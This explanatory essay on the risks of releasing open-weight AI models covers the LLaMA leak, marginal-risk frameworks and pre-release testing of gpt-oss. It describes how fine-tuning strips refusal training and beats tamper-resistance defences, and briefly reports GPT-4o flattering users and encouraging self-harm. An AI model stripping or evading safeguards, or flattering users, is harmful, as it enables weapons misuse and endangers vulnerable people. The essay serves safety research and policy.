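The benefits of open weights are varied and hard to add up. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that a hospital or bank can run an open model without sending confidential data to another company, and that developers can adapt one to languages the original developer neglected. Scientists can repeat an experiment on the same model years later, whereas companies regularly retire their hosted models. Some research needs a model without filters, such as a project that simulated online behavior, including abuse. Demand for creative use was obvious before Stable Diffusion's public release, when Stability AI's roughly 10,000 testers were making 1.7 million pictures a day.

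The best-documented harm is sexual imagery of real people made without their consent. People had produced such pictures with Photoshop for years, and users of one Telegram bot had generated more than 100,000 sexualised images of women by 2020. But Kapoor and colleagues found that open models had made the abuse much easier. Someone with a little skill could fine-tune a model on photographs of a particular woman, and people with no skill could then use the result. Many of these models ran on a laptop or even a phone. Kapoor and colleagues cite several incidents and warn that AI-generated imagery of child sexual abuse might overwhelm the police.

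These findings concern open image models in general, and nobody can say how much of the abuse would have happened without Stable Diffusion. Another group might have published a similar model within months. But Google had cited the risk of harassment as a reason to keep Imagen private, and the abuse that followed showed that at least this concern was justified.

### LLaMA and the problem of many keyholders

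Meta tried a compromise between hosting a model and publishing it. On 24 February 2023 it announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. A week later, somebody posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. People shared copies through BitTorrent, a system that passes files directly between users' computers, so Meta could not stop the sharing by getting a central server shut down.

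In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They criticised the weak protection around the release and asked how Meta had assessed the risks beforehand. Six weeks later, Meta let almost anyone, including most businesses, download Llama 2, and it did the same with Llama 3 in 2024.

The LLaMA leak did not oblige Meta to release Llama 2's weights, because Llama 2 was a new model that Meta could have kept on its own servers. Meta also had commercial reasons to release models openly. It once described open-source AI as a way to "control our own destiny", according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), an essay in favour of open release. By then, Meta was citing "novel safety concerns" as a reason to withhold its most capable models.

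Other developers gained a lot from Meta's decision. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training the Llama 2 models would have cost around $6 million at early 2024 prices, and anyone who downloaded them avoided that expense. By August 2025, developers had shared 140,000 modified versions of Llama models. Many of those versions may have had few users, so the number is a better measure of activity than of usefulness.

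The failure of LLaMA's access restrictions illustrates a weakest-link problem, because the weights stayed private only as long as every approved researcher protected them. If each recipient has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking a model, deliberately or carelessly, the chance of a leak is 0.4% with four recipients, the number of institutions that studied GPT-2 for OpenAI. It rises to 63% with 1,000 recipients, roughly the number that had Stable Diffusion before its public release, and to 95% with 3,000. Careful vetting lowers the risk per person, but each of those 3,000 people would have to be about 750 times less likely to leak the model to bring the overall chance back to 0.4%.

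By approving so many people, Meta also increased the number who could decide to publish LLaMA. Only Meta could release the model before February 2023, but afterwards any recipient could do so, whether because they thought it should be public or because they just wanted attention. A leaker also faces few of the consequences, since outsiders would blame Meta, as the senators did.

### How to measure marginal risk

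By late 2023, the two sides of the argument over open weights were often answering different questions. One side pointed to harmful things people could do with open models, and the other replied that people could already do those things without them. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues tried to settle such disputes by measuring marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing substitutes make possible. They applied their six-step framework to two kinds of misuse.

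| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat and who poses it | Lone hackers, small groups and states | Individuals and online groups, who target acquaintances and celebrities |
| Describe the risk without open models | Attackers already had free automated tools | Photoshop and face-swapping programs already existed |
| Describe the defences without open models | Layered security, and rewards for people who report flaws | Platforms could remove known images |
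| Look for evidence that open models add risk | No known case of successful malicious use | Many real cases, some involving models tuned to one victim |
| Ask how easily society can defend itself | Defenders can use the same models | Nobody can withdraw the general models, but websites can ban the tuned ones |
| State the uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and use it | Abuse may continue on small or encrypted platforms |
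| Result in early 2024 | Low marginal risk | Considerable marginal risk |

The fourth step depends on what the model is compared with. A model that accurately describes a dangerous virus adds little risk if a web search turns up the same facts. A hosted model is also an imperfect standard of safety, since users sometimes get around its filters. Kapoor and colleagues therefore wanted researchers to test how well the safeguards on closed models worked before assuming that open ones were worse.

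When Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found six incomplete. Four had no evidence of marginal risk. The studies of biological weapons and cyberattacks, for instance, described what attackers might do with open models without establishing how dangerous those attackers already were. Kapoor and colleagues stressed that an incomplete study could still be right, but that it had not shown that open models increased the danger. The study of non-consensual sexual imagery was among the six, although their own analysis found that risk to be considerable. A missing baseline is therefore a reason to do more research and only weak evidence of how safe a release is.

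The 25 authors came mainly from universities, but they included employees of Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, all of which benefit from open releases. They acknowledged that their method does not weigh risks against benefits, that it can't account for kinds of harm nobody has thought of, and that they had not applied it to scenarios in which AI systems escape human control. They offered it as a way to assess risk, and a developer would need more than that to decide whether to publish.

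### The American review of 2024

In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study the risks and benefits of open weights. One of its agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), collected 332 public comments and reported in July 2024. It concluded that the evidence was not enough to justify restrictions or to rule them out in the future. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act, including by tracking how long open models took to match the abilities of closed ones. This would give officials some warning of what the public would soon be able to download.

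NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) counted a risk from open weights as marginal only if it passed three tests. It had to exceed the risk from closed weights, the risk from smaller models or other technology such as search engines, and the risk from weights already in circulation. The last test is practical, since no restriction can recall a published model. NTIA added that the existence of unsafe open models did not make it wise to publish another.

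NTIA also admitted that its evidence would tend to arrive late, because researchers mostly study models that developers have already released. Proof that a model is too dangerous to publish might therefore come only after publication. Biden's order concerned models with at least tens of billions of parameters, and NTIA's review excluded those with fewer than 10 billion. That left out Stable Diffusion, the open model with the clearest record of abuse, whose file of a few gigabytes is far too small to hold 10 billion parameters at ordinary precision.

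### What changed after 2024

The conclusions of 2024 depended on what models could do then. NTIA stated that no model, open or closed, gave people who wanted to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons more help than the internet did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to write, records that within about a year, several leading developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

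In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the larger version scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. These scores suggest that a web search is no longer an adequate baseline for measuring marginal risk, but they do not show that a novice could build a weapon, because answering questions about laboratory work is much easier than doing it.

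The low rating for automated flaw-finding is also harder to defend now. Kapoor and colleagues gave it partly because they knew of no attacker who had used an open model successfully, and they assumed that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically. By October 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro could turn most of the recently disclosed flaws in Moonshot's test into working attacks. Defenders can use the same model, so its net effect is harder to judge than its test score. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still describes the additional risk from open models as unclear.

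### Ten small steps

The framework is very useful because it compares a model with existing substitutes, which keeps people from blaming the model for facts available in any library. But once a model is published, it counts as a substitute for the next one. Suppose a rule allows any release that adds no more than 5% to the expected harm from AI misuse, and ten developers in turn each publish a model that adds 3%. Every release passes, but together they raise the expected harm by 34% (1.03^10 ≈ 1.34), and 24 such releases would double it.

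The arithmetic applies only if each model is a little more dangerous than the last. If ten developers publish equally capable models, the later ones may add almost nothing, and the marginal-risk argument works as intended. The argument has a problem when models keep getting more capable and developers measure each release against the most recent one.

A model's marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline chosen. On Moonshot's exploit test, K3.1 Pro added no danger beyond that of DeepSeek's slightly stronger model, but it solved more than twice as many tasks as Moonshot's own previous model. A "pre-AI" baseline stays fixed, for example at the technology of 2023, while a "post-AI" baseline includes the riskiest models already available and so rises as developers release riskier ones. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers' safety policies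 were inconsistent about which one they used.

Some companies' rules allow the baseline for judging risk to rise with the capabilities of competitors' models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. From October 2024 it could consider doing so if another developer reached a dangerous level of ability without equivalent safeguards, though it would then have to press the American government to regulate. OpenAI promised that if it relaxed its safeguards for this reason, it would announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. Meta had the loosest test. It classed a model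 as "critical" only if a catastrophe would not happen without it, so if two models were equally dangerous, in principle neither might qualify.

Williams and colleagues warn that such provisions let the least responsible company set the standard for the whole industry. They also doubt the claim that copying a careless rival does no harm. It holds only if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from having two models instead of one. The claim doesn't apply to accidents, because more people receive dangerous medical advice as more people use an unsafe model.

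### Who is to blame for the tenth release

Defenders of open release can reply that it is unfair to stop the tenth developer in the example, which added only 3%, because nine others had already brought the total close to 34%. Stopping it may also achieve little, because attackers keep the nine earlier models while legitimate users lose the tenth. NTIA valued the marginal approach for a similar reason, as protection against rules stricter for open models than for equally risky alternatives. The AI Frontiers essay goes further and argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default, and restrict them only when they have confident evidence of a risk that they cannot reduce in a less burdensome way. It warns that businesses and public agencies will otherwise have to rent essential technology from a handful of companies.

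The law does not always accept the argument that the harm would have happened anyway. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who breathes asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause a fatal cancer. Removing any one mine would not have prevented the illness, but courts in some countries would hold all five liable. The blog post *marginal risk is bs* makes the moral version of this point. It argues that "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes an acceptable excuse, but rarely when other people's lives are at stake.

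The post also resolves part of the dispute by criticising only the habit of treating marginal-risk reasoning as good policy for everyone, not its use by a single developer. A developer can sensibly ask what its own release will change, and the answer may be very little. A government or an industry association has to ask what happens if every developer follows the same rule, much as Shevlane and Dafoe proposed for publication in general. The defenders' reply is a strong argument against blaming the tenth developer to release a model, but a much weaker one against setting a limit before the first release.

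### Proposals for an absolute limit

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) accepts that marginal risk helps keep regulation proportionate, but only after companies or regulators have set a stable threshold for tolerable risk. Without one, small increases in risk can add up unnoticed. The report adds that total risk need not rise with every release, because better defences can keep it down even as models improve. An absolute limit would therefore apply to the risk that remains after society has adapted, which is harder to measure than a model's test score.

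*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, produced it jointly with Z.AI, a company that publishes open-weight models. The framework sorts models into three zones. Developers may fully publish the weights of a green-zone model, may release a yellow-zone model only in stages or to approved users, and must suspend the release of a red-zone model. Because people who download the weights can remove a model's safeguards, the framework requires developers to judge the model by what a skilled and well-funded group could make it do after modifying it. For the same reason, an open model should enter a stricter zone at a lower level of ability than a hosted one.

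Tse and colleagues still use marginal risk. They would require less scrutiny for models well below the frontier, and they ask developers to review periodically whether many small increases in risk have added up. Their red lines also have no single numerical threshold. Whether a model crosses one depends partly on how well society can withstand the harm, and developers may disagree about that as much as about the model.

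If developers share a limit on total risk, it also gives them a reason to publish early when they expect others to use up the allowance. And if the total is already too high when regulators adopt the limit, only better defences can lower it, because the old models remain in circulation even if new releases stop.

A developer can also adopt a limit without letting anyone check it. In 2025 Meta published the weights of its most advanced models, and Özcan and colleagues found no public assessment of them against Meta's own safety framework. The framework did not require Meta to publish one. They add that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release openly.

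## 2023 to 2026: why open weights cannot be recalled, and what can be done before release

A developer has to limit a model's risks before it publishes the weights, because it cannot take them back if it later finds a mistake. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the previous version. In August it published gpt-oss, and people were soon downloading the larger version from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that OpenAI could not have reversed that release.

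### What a developer loses at publication

A developer can delete its download page, and a site such as Hugging Face can remove copies that other people uploaded. This makes a model harder to find, but every copy on a private machine still works.

The developer can also publish a corrected version, but Tse and colleagues note that a correction helps only if the people who run the model adopt it. Most users want security patches for ordinary software because the patches protect them, but a patch that makes a model refuse dangerous requests mainly protects other people, and an attacker has good reason not to install it.

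Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it also can no longer see how people use the model. It can't spot and block attackers, and it loses evidence that would help it decide about its next release. Tse and colleagues suggest studying misuse of similar hosted models instead, along with modified versions that people share publicly. Researchers have tried embedding hidden identifying marks in a model's output, but common modifications can make those marks undetectable.

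Finally, the developer can no longer enforce safeguards outside the model, such as programs that screen requests and answers. It can publish these programs with the weights to help honest users avoid accidents, but anyone running the model can switch them off.

Hosted models still carry risk, because users sometimes get around their filters and some developers sell fine-tuning services that customers can use to weaken a model's safety training. Published weights also have the benefit of remaining available, which helps scientists who want to repeat an experiment on the same model. But a developer that learns of a problem can respond if it hosts the model, and can do little more than warn people if it has published the weights.

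### Why refusal training gives little protection

One safeguard remains in downloaded weights, the training that teaches a model to decline dangerous requests. This refusal training is easy to remove. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 explanation that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and leaves them in place. More training can remove the wrapper and bring the abilities back.

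Researchers also found in 2023 that fine-tuning on a few examples could undo safety training, and that ordinary fine-tuning could weaken it by accident. OpenAI confirmed that safety training gives little protection when it tested gpt-oss before release. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that they reduced the model's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero while preserving its performance on general tests.

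Only one person needs the skill to remove a model's safeguards, because that person can share the modified model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, counted thousands of models on Hugging Face with their safeguards deliberately removed, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss. A developer should therefore assume that attackers will have a version of its model that never refuses.

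### The value of waiting

Suppose a release has a 0.8 probability of benefiting society by 10 units and a 0.2 probability of harming it by 30. Releasing now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 units on average, so a developer that had to decide today should release.

Now suppose the developer can wait a year and learn which case holds. It will then release only in the good case, for an average benefit of 0.8 × 10 = 8. If a year's delay makes a benefit worth 10% less, waiting is worth 7.2 today, more than three times as much as releasing now. Economists call the gain from keeping a choice open "option value".

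Waiting is valuable here because release is permanent. Suppose the developer instead offers hosted access now and, in the bad case, shuts the service down after a tenth of the harm has occurred. This option is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 3 = 7.4, slightly more than waiting. This assumes that hosting brings the same benefits as open weights, but it brings fewer to people who need to modify the model or keep their data on their own machines.

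A rival makes waiting less attractive. Let q be the probability that a rival publishes the same capability at the end of the year, whatever the first developer has learned. Society then faces the original gamble a year late, which is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 today. Waiting is therefore worth

7.2(1 − q) + 1.8q = 7.2 − 5.4q.

This is more than 2 unless q is greater than about 96%. The threshold is high because the developer loses only 0.2 by waiting if the rival publishes, but gains 5.2 if the rival does not. So "somebody else will publish it next year" is a weak reason to publish today unless the developer is almost certain of it.

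Private gain is one of several things that can reverse this result. If the developer would earn more than 5.2 by being first, it will prefer to release now even if it also counts every benefit and harm to society. Competition can therefore matter more because it puts profits at stake than because a rival might make waiting pointless.

Defenders may also need the model immediately. If attackers already have something similar, a year's delay could remove much more than 10% of the benefit. Waiting is the worse choice if the delay reduces the benefit from 10 to less than about 2.8.

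Learning may also be too slow to justify waiting. If newer models halve the benefit of a release every six months, it falls from 10 to 2.5 in a year. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 2.5 = 1.8, slightly less than the 2 from releasing at once. If the benefit does not fall but the developer learns nothing during the year, waiting is also worth 1.8. Some facts, such as how many defenders will use a model, may become clear only after release, although a hosted or staged release can provide some of this information.

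However, even a weak test can justify a delay when releasing a dangerous model does three times as much harm as releasing a safe one does good. Suppose the developer's tests catch only one dangerous model in ten but never raise a false alarm. Waiting a year for them is still worth 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 − 0.18 × 30) = 2.34.

### How OpenAI attacked its own model

In July 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of gpt-oss to do more safety tests. Developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI instead tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity before its release.

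OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists two questions the company wanted to answer. The first was whether attackers could fine-tune the model to "High" capability under OpenAI's safety rules, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat. The second, about marginal risk, was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology.

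Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time. This attacker could collect specialised data but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. To simulate this attacker, the team used OpenAI's own best training methods to give one version of gpt-oss extra training in biology and web browsing, and to train another on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

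The main comparison was with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it scored about as well as o3 on average and three to five points above R1-0528, an open model from DeepSeek.

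Extra training made little difference in cybersecurity. On simulated networks, every model failed every task unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the modified gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. They thought so many attempts might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but would probably deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

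On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored about as well as unmodified gpt-oss. OpenAI concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier, and it published the weights.

Wallace and colleagues did not give the other open models the same harmful training, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. Other weaknesses would tend to make it look less dangerous than it was. The training data was fairly small, most of the tests used harmless tasks as substitutes for dangerous ones, and a real attacker might find a better method. Wallace and colleagues also warned that small increases in risk could add up over a series of releases.

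### What the outside reviewers could check

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method before the release (METR, 2025). It made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. OpenAI had asked only for improvements it could make within 14 working days. METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. It worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for its published account.

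OpenAI at least partly followed all six recommendations that METR considered most urgent. For example, it added training on faulty laboratory procedures, because one of the biology tests asked models to find such faults. According to METR, o3 had already beaten OpenAI's expert baseline on the other three biology tests, so this one could have a large influence on whether a model counted as High.

The sixth urgent recommendation was to give clear criteria for a High rating. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not disclose them or explain how it chose them. METR could judge whether OpenAI had tried hard enough to make gpt-oss dangerous, but without the thresholds, nobody outside the company could tell what result would have stopped the release. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 had the same problem six years earlier.

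The review also left out attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights. Someone with few skills could download that version, so a test of what one attacker can do alone may miss what that attacker could do with a model that well-meaning developers have already retrained.

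### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Another approach is to keep a model from learning dangerous information. O'Brien and colleagues, several of whom worked at the UK AI Security Institute, tested this with biology. They used a list of key terms to flag suspicious documents, which made up about 8% of the main training data. The strictest version of the filter removed them all. In a milder version, a small language model read the flagged documents from the last part of training and put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

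The team then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Models trained on filtered data scored much lower on questions about topics related to biological weapons, but did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated tests. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, where each step adjusts the weights once after a batch of examples. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text.

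This is a large improvement, but the attack was still cheap, taking about 17 hours on two Nvidia processors. O'Brien and colleagues did not establish how well the models would resist a much longer attack. Collecting the right texts may be harder than paying for the computing time, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* calls it unclear whether that difficulty would seriously hold attackers back.

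A filtered model can still use dangerous information that it is given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when each question came with the relevant summary. A technique that disrupts a model's handling of dangerous subjects reduced this problem, but every combination of defences they tested failed when they both fine-tuned the model and gave it the text. They add that a person with a good search tool could often find the information without the model, so the model's extra help might be limited.

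Other results have been less encouraging. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data, yet the model was about as good at biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability without this reduction. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of models at Anthropic. The models' accuracy above random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33%, and their useful abilities did not suffer. Filtering seems to work best when the developer removes nearly everything on a subject, but this also removes more useful information.

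Filtering training data may work less well for hacking than for biology, because the skills needed to attack a program overlap heavily with those needed to write or repair one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* treats the value of filtering for such closely linked skills as an open question.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can also try to make safeguards harder to remove from a model that has already learned something dangerous. One method from 2024, called TAR, simulates removal attempts during training and adjusts the model so that the safeguards survive them. In principle, this would let a developer protect an existing model without training a new one.

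Later tests of these defences have mostly gone badly. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their own comparison because it needed a lot of computing power and was hard to run reliably. They cite two earlier studies in which it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent and less capable on unrelated tasks. Developers of such defences often report that a model withstood training on thousands or tens of thousands of hostile examples. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best ones last for only several hundred training steps.

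Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made the comparison more systematic in *TamperBench*, testing 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering with many settings for each. Five of the models had extra defences, including TAR. They counted only attacks that left a model with at least 90% of its original score on a general knowledge test, since an attacker has little use for a model that has lost its other knowledge. They rated harmful answers from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly the model complied. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one attack.

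The inventors' results probably differ from later ones because the tests used different attacks. A defence can work very well against the attacks its inventors trained it on, but an attacker can try others. A publisher of open weights also needs the defence to resist attacks not yet invented, because the publisher cannot strengthen copies that people have already downloaded. Tamper resistance may still be worth adding if it makes misuse harder, but current methods are too weak to be the main reason for a release.

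### Putting dangerous knowledge in removable parts

Filtering a model's training data removes knowledge for every user, including vaccine researchers. A developer could train a second, unfiltered model for approved users, but training a frontier model twice is very expensive. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to get both versions from one training run. Most of the team worked at AE Studio, a technology company, and collaborated with Anthropic.

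The GRAM training method divides a model into a large core and several small modules, one for each sensitive subject. Training on virology papers, for example, always updates the virology module but updates the core only part of the time, so most of the specialised knowledge collects in the module. After training, the developer can switch the module on for an approved laboratory and delete it for everyone else. Four modules give 2⁴ = 16 possible versions of the model.

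Roland and colleagues measured performance by how long an ordinary model would have to train to predict a type of text equally well. A score of 0.6 matches the ordinary model after 60% of its training. In a first experiment with children's stories, the team's model scored 0.95 on specialised topics that were left switched on, compared with 0.96 for separately trained, filtered models.

The next experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the data, and producing five versions took a fifth as much training compute. GRAM did better than filtering when half of the training data had no subject labels. It scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, where lower is better, while filtering scored 0.85 because it had let the unlabelled texts into the core. This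 advantage matters in practice because nobody can label trillions of words perfectly.

A developer could publish the model's core without its dangerous modules and offer the complete model only through its own servers. People would get most of the benefits of open weights, and approved specialists could still use the complete model. Anthropic, which sells hosted access and helped with the research, described this approach in July 2026 as a possible way to make open models safer.

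The evidence is still preliminary. The largest model in the experiments had 5 billion parameters, while the largest open models have trillions. Even with a module removed, larger models were better at the forbidden subject than smaller ones, although they fell further behind an ordinary model of the same size. Roland and colleagues tested resistance to hostile fine-tuning with only about half a million tokens, some 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used. They expect an attacker with more data to recover part of what they removed. They do not know whether the separation would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They say Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its products.

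A developer could also publish most of a model's layers and keep the rest on its servers, but attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers, especially small ones. Or it could encrypt the model so that people can run it without reading the weights. Existing encryption of this kind works only for models with tens of millions of parameters, so it is far from practical for a frontier model.

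### Which tests can justify a permanent decision

Pre-release tests are much better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* cites the machine-learning researcher David Krueger, who made this point to Canada's House of Commons in February 2026. That month, Anthropic admitted that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction. Because Anthropic hosts the model, it can add safeguards if it learns more, whereas a developer that had published the weights could not add them to copies already downloaded.

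In the earlier example, suppose the chance that a release is harmful is 20%, and a test catches half of all dangerous models without ever flagging a safe one. Passing the test raises the average value of releasing a model from 2 to about 5.6, but about 11% of the models that pass will still be dangerous.

A useful test therefore has to examine what attackers can make from the weights. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and attackers with resources comparable to those of the model's developer. These groups help each other. For example, a professional team can modify a model that ordinary users then download, which a test covering only novices working alone would miss.

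The developer should also describe the attacker before it sees any results. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes doing so with six attributes:

- technical sophistication;
- prior knowledge of the subject;
- organisational capacity;
- operational infrastructure;
- money;
- the time available.

The paper compares this to medical trials, in which researchers record in advance how they will analyse the data. Without such a record, a developer that gets a worrying result can then decide that no realistic attacker would have had the necessary skill or money. OpenAI described the skills and budget of its hypothetical attacker in the published study, after METR asked it to make them clearer.

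METR would prefer developers to publish their thresholds for stopping a release and keep them unchanged from one model to the next. Because new tests keep appearing, it would also accept regular updates if the developer shares them with the public or outside reviewers before using them. Tse and colleagues add that a developer should repeat the relevant tests whenever it substantially changes the training data, the training method or the tools a model can use.

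Even a test that meets all these conditions gives little evidence about what a model could do with methods discovered after its release. People have often improved existing models with a little extra training or by letting them reason for longer. This is a good reason to leave a wide margin below the threshold.

### What developers tell the public

Few developers publish tests of this kind. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* examined the documents for ten of the most downloaded open models released in 2025, one per developer. The table shows how much information those documents contain on removing harmful training data and testing the model after hostile modification.

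| Developer and model | Harmful training data | Tests of a modified model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | A paragraph | A separate paper |
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | A whole section | Nothing |
| Microsoft, Phi-4 | A paragraph | Nothing |
| Nvidia, Nemotron Nano | A paragraph | Nothing |
| Alibaba, Qwen3 | One to three sentences | Nothing |
| Google, Gemma 3 | One to three sentences | Nothing |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Nothing | Nothing |
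| LG, EXAONE Deep | Nothing | Nothing |
| Z.AI, GLM-4.5 | Nothing | Nothing |
| GSAI-ML, LLaDA-8B | Nothing | Nothing |

None of the ten developers mentioned a staged release or training for tamper resistance. The table measures document length, not the quality of the work, and a developer may have run tests that it did not report. Some of these models were small enough that elaborate tests would have been excessive. But DeepSeek's R1 was close to the frontier when it came out, so the tests missing from its documents matter more than those missing for an 8-billion-parameter research model.

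Some developers have since become more careful. In August 2026, Z.AI released GLM-5.3 first to selected security partners because of the model's dual-use risks. It then opened hosted access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues present this as good practice, though Z.AI helped write their framework.

Careful testing by one developer does not oblige others to do the same. Özcan and colleagues note that within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. The two companies may have had good private reasons to think these releases were safe, but outsiders had to trust their judgment.

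## 2025 and 2026: open releases from China and the pressure of competition

A developer that spends weeks on tests like the ones OpenAI ran on gpt-oss may fall behind a rival that skips them. Under this pressure, developers can take risks that none of them would take without competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how this happens in a race to build the first very powerful AI.

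### A race in which the winner sets everyone's risk

In the model, each of n teams has a random level of capability between 0 and μ. Each chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the losers' precautions.

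A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures its enmity towards its rivals. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

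se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en).

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. It rises with the number of teams (n) and their enmity (e), and falls when capability matters more (a higher μ), because cutting corners then gives a team less of an advantage.

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know their own capability, and teams that know every team's capability. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated with their formulas.

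| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak compensates by taking fewer precautions. The title of a 2026 experimental paper, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, suggests the same. When everyone's capability is public, the leader wins but takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, so a close race is dangerous. Adding teams nearly always increases the danger. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, because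 a weak, reckless team is then unlikely to beat many others.

In the model, teams compete in a single race for a final prize, whereas AI developers release new AI models every few months and can learn from earlier mistakes. Every precaution in the model also slows a team down, but in practice some precautions, such as protecting the weights from theft, may help a company keep its lead.

### Why agreeing on the danger is not enough

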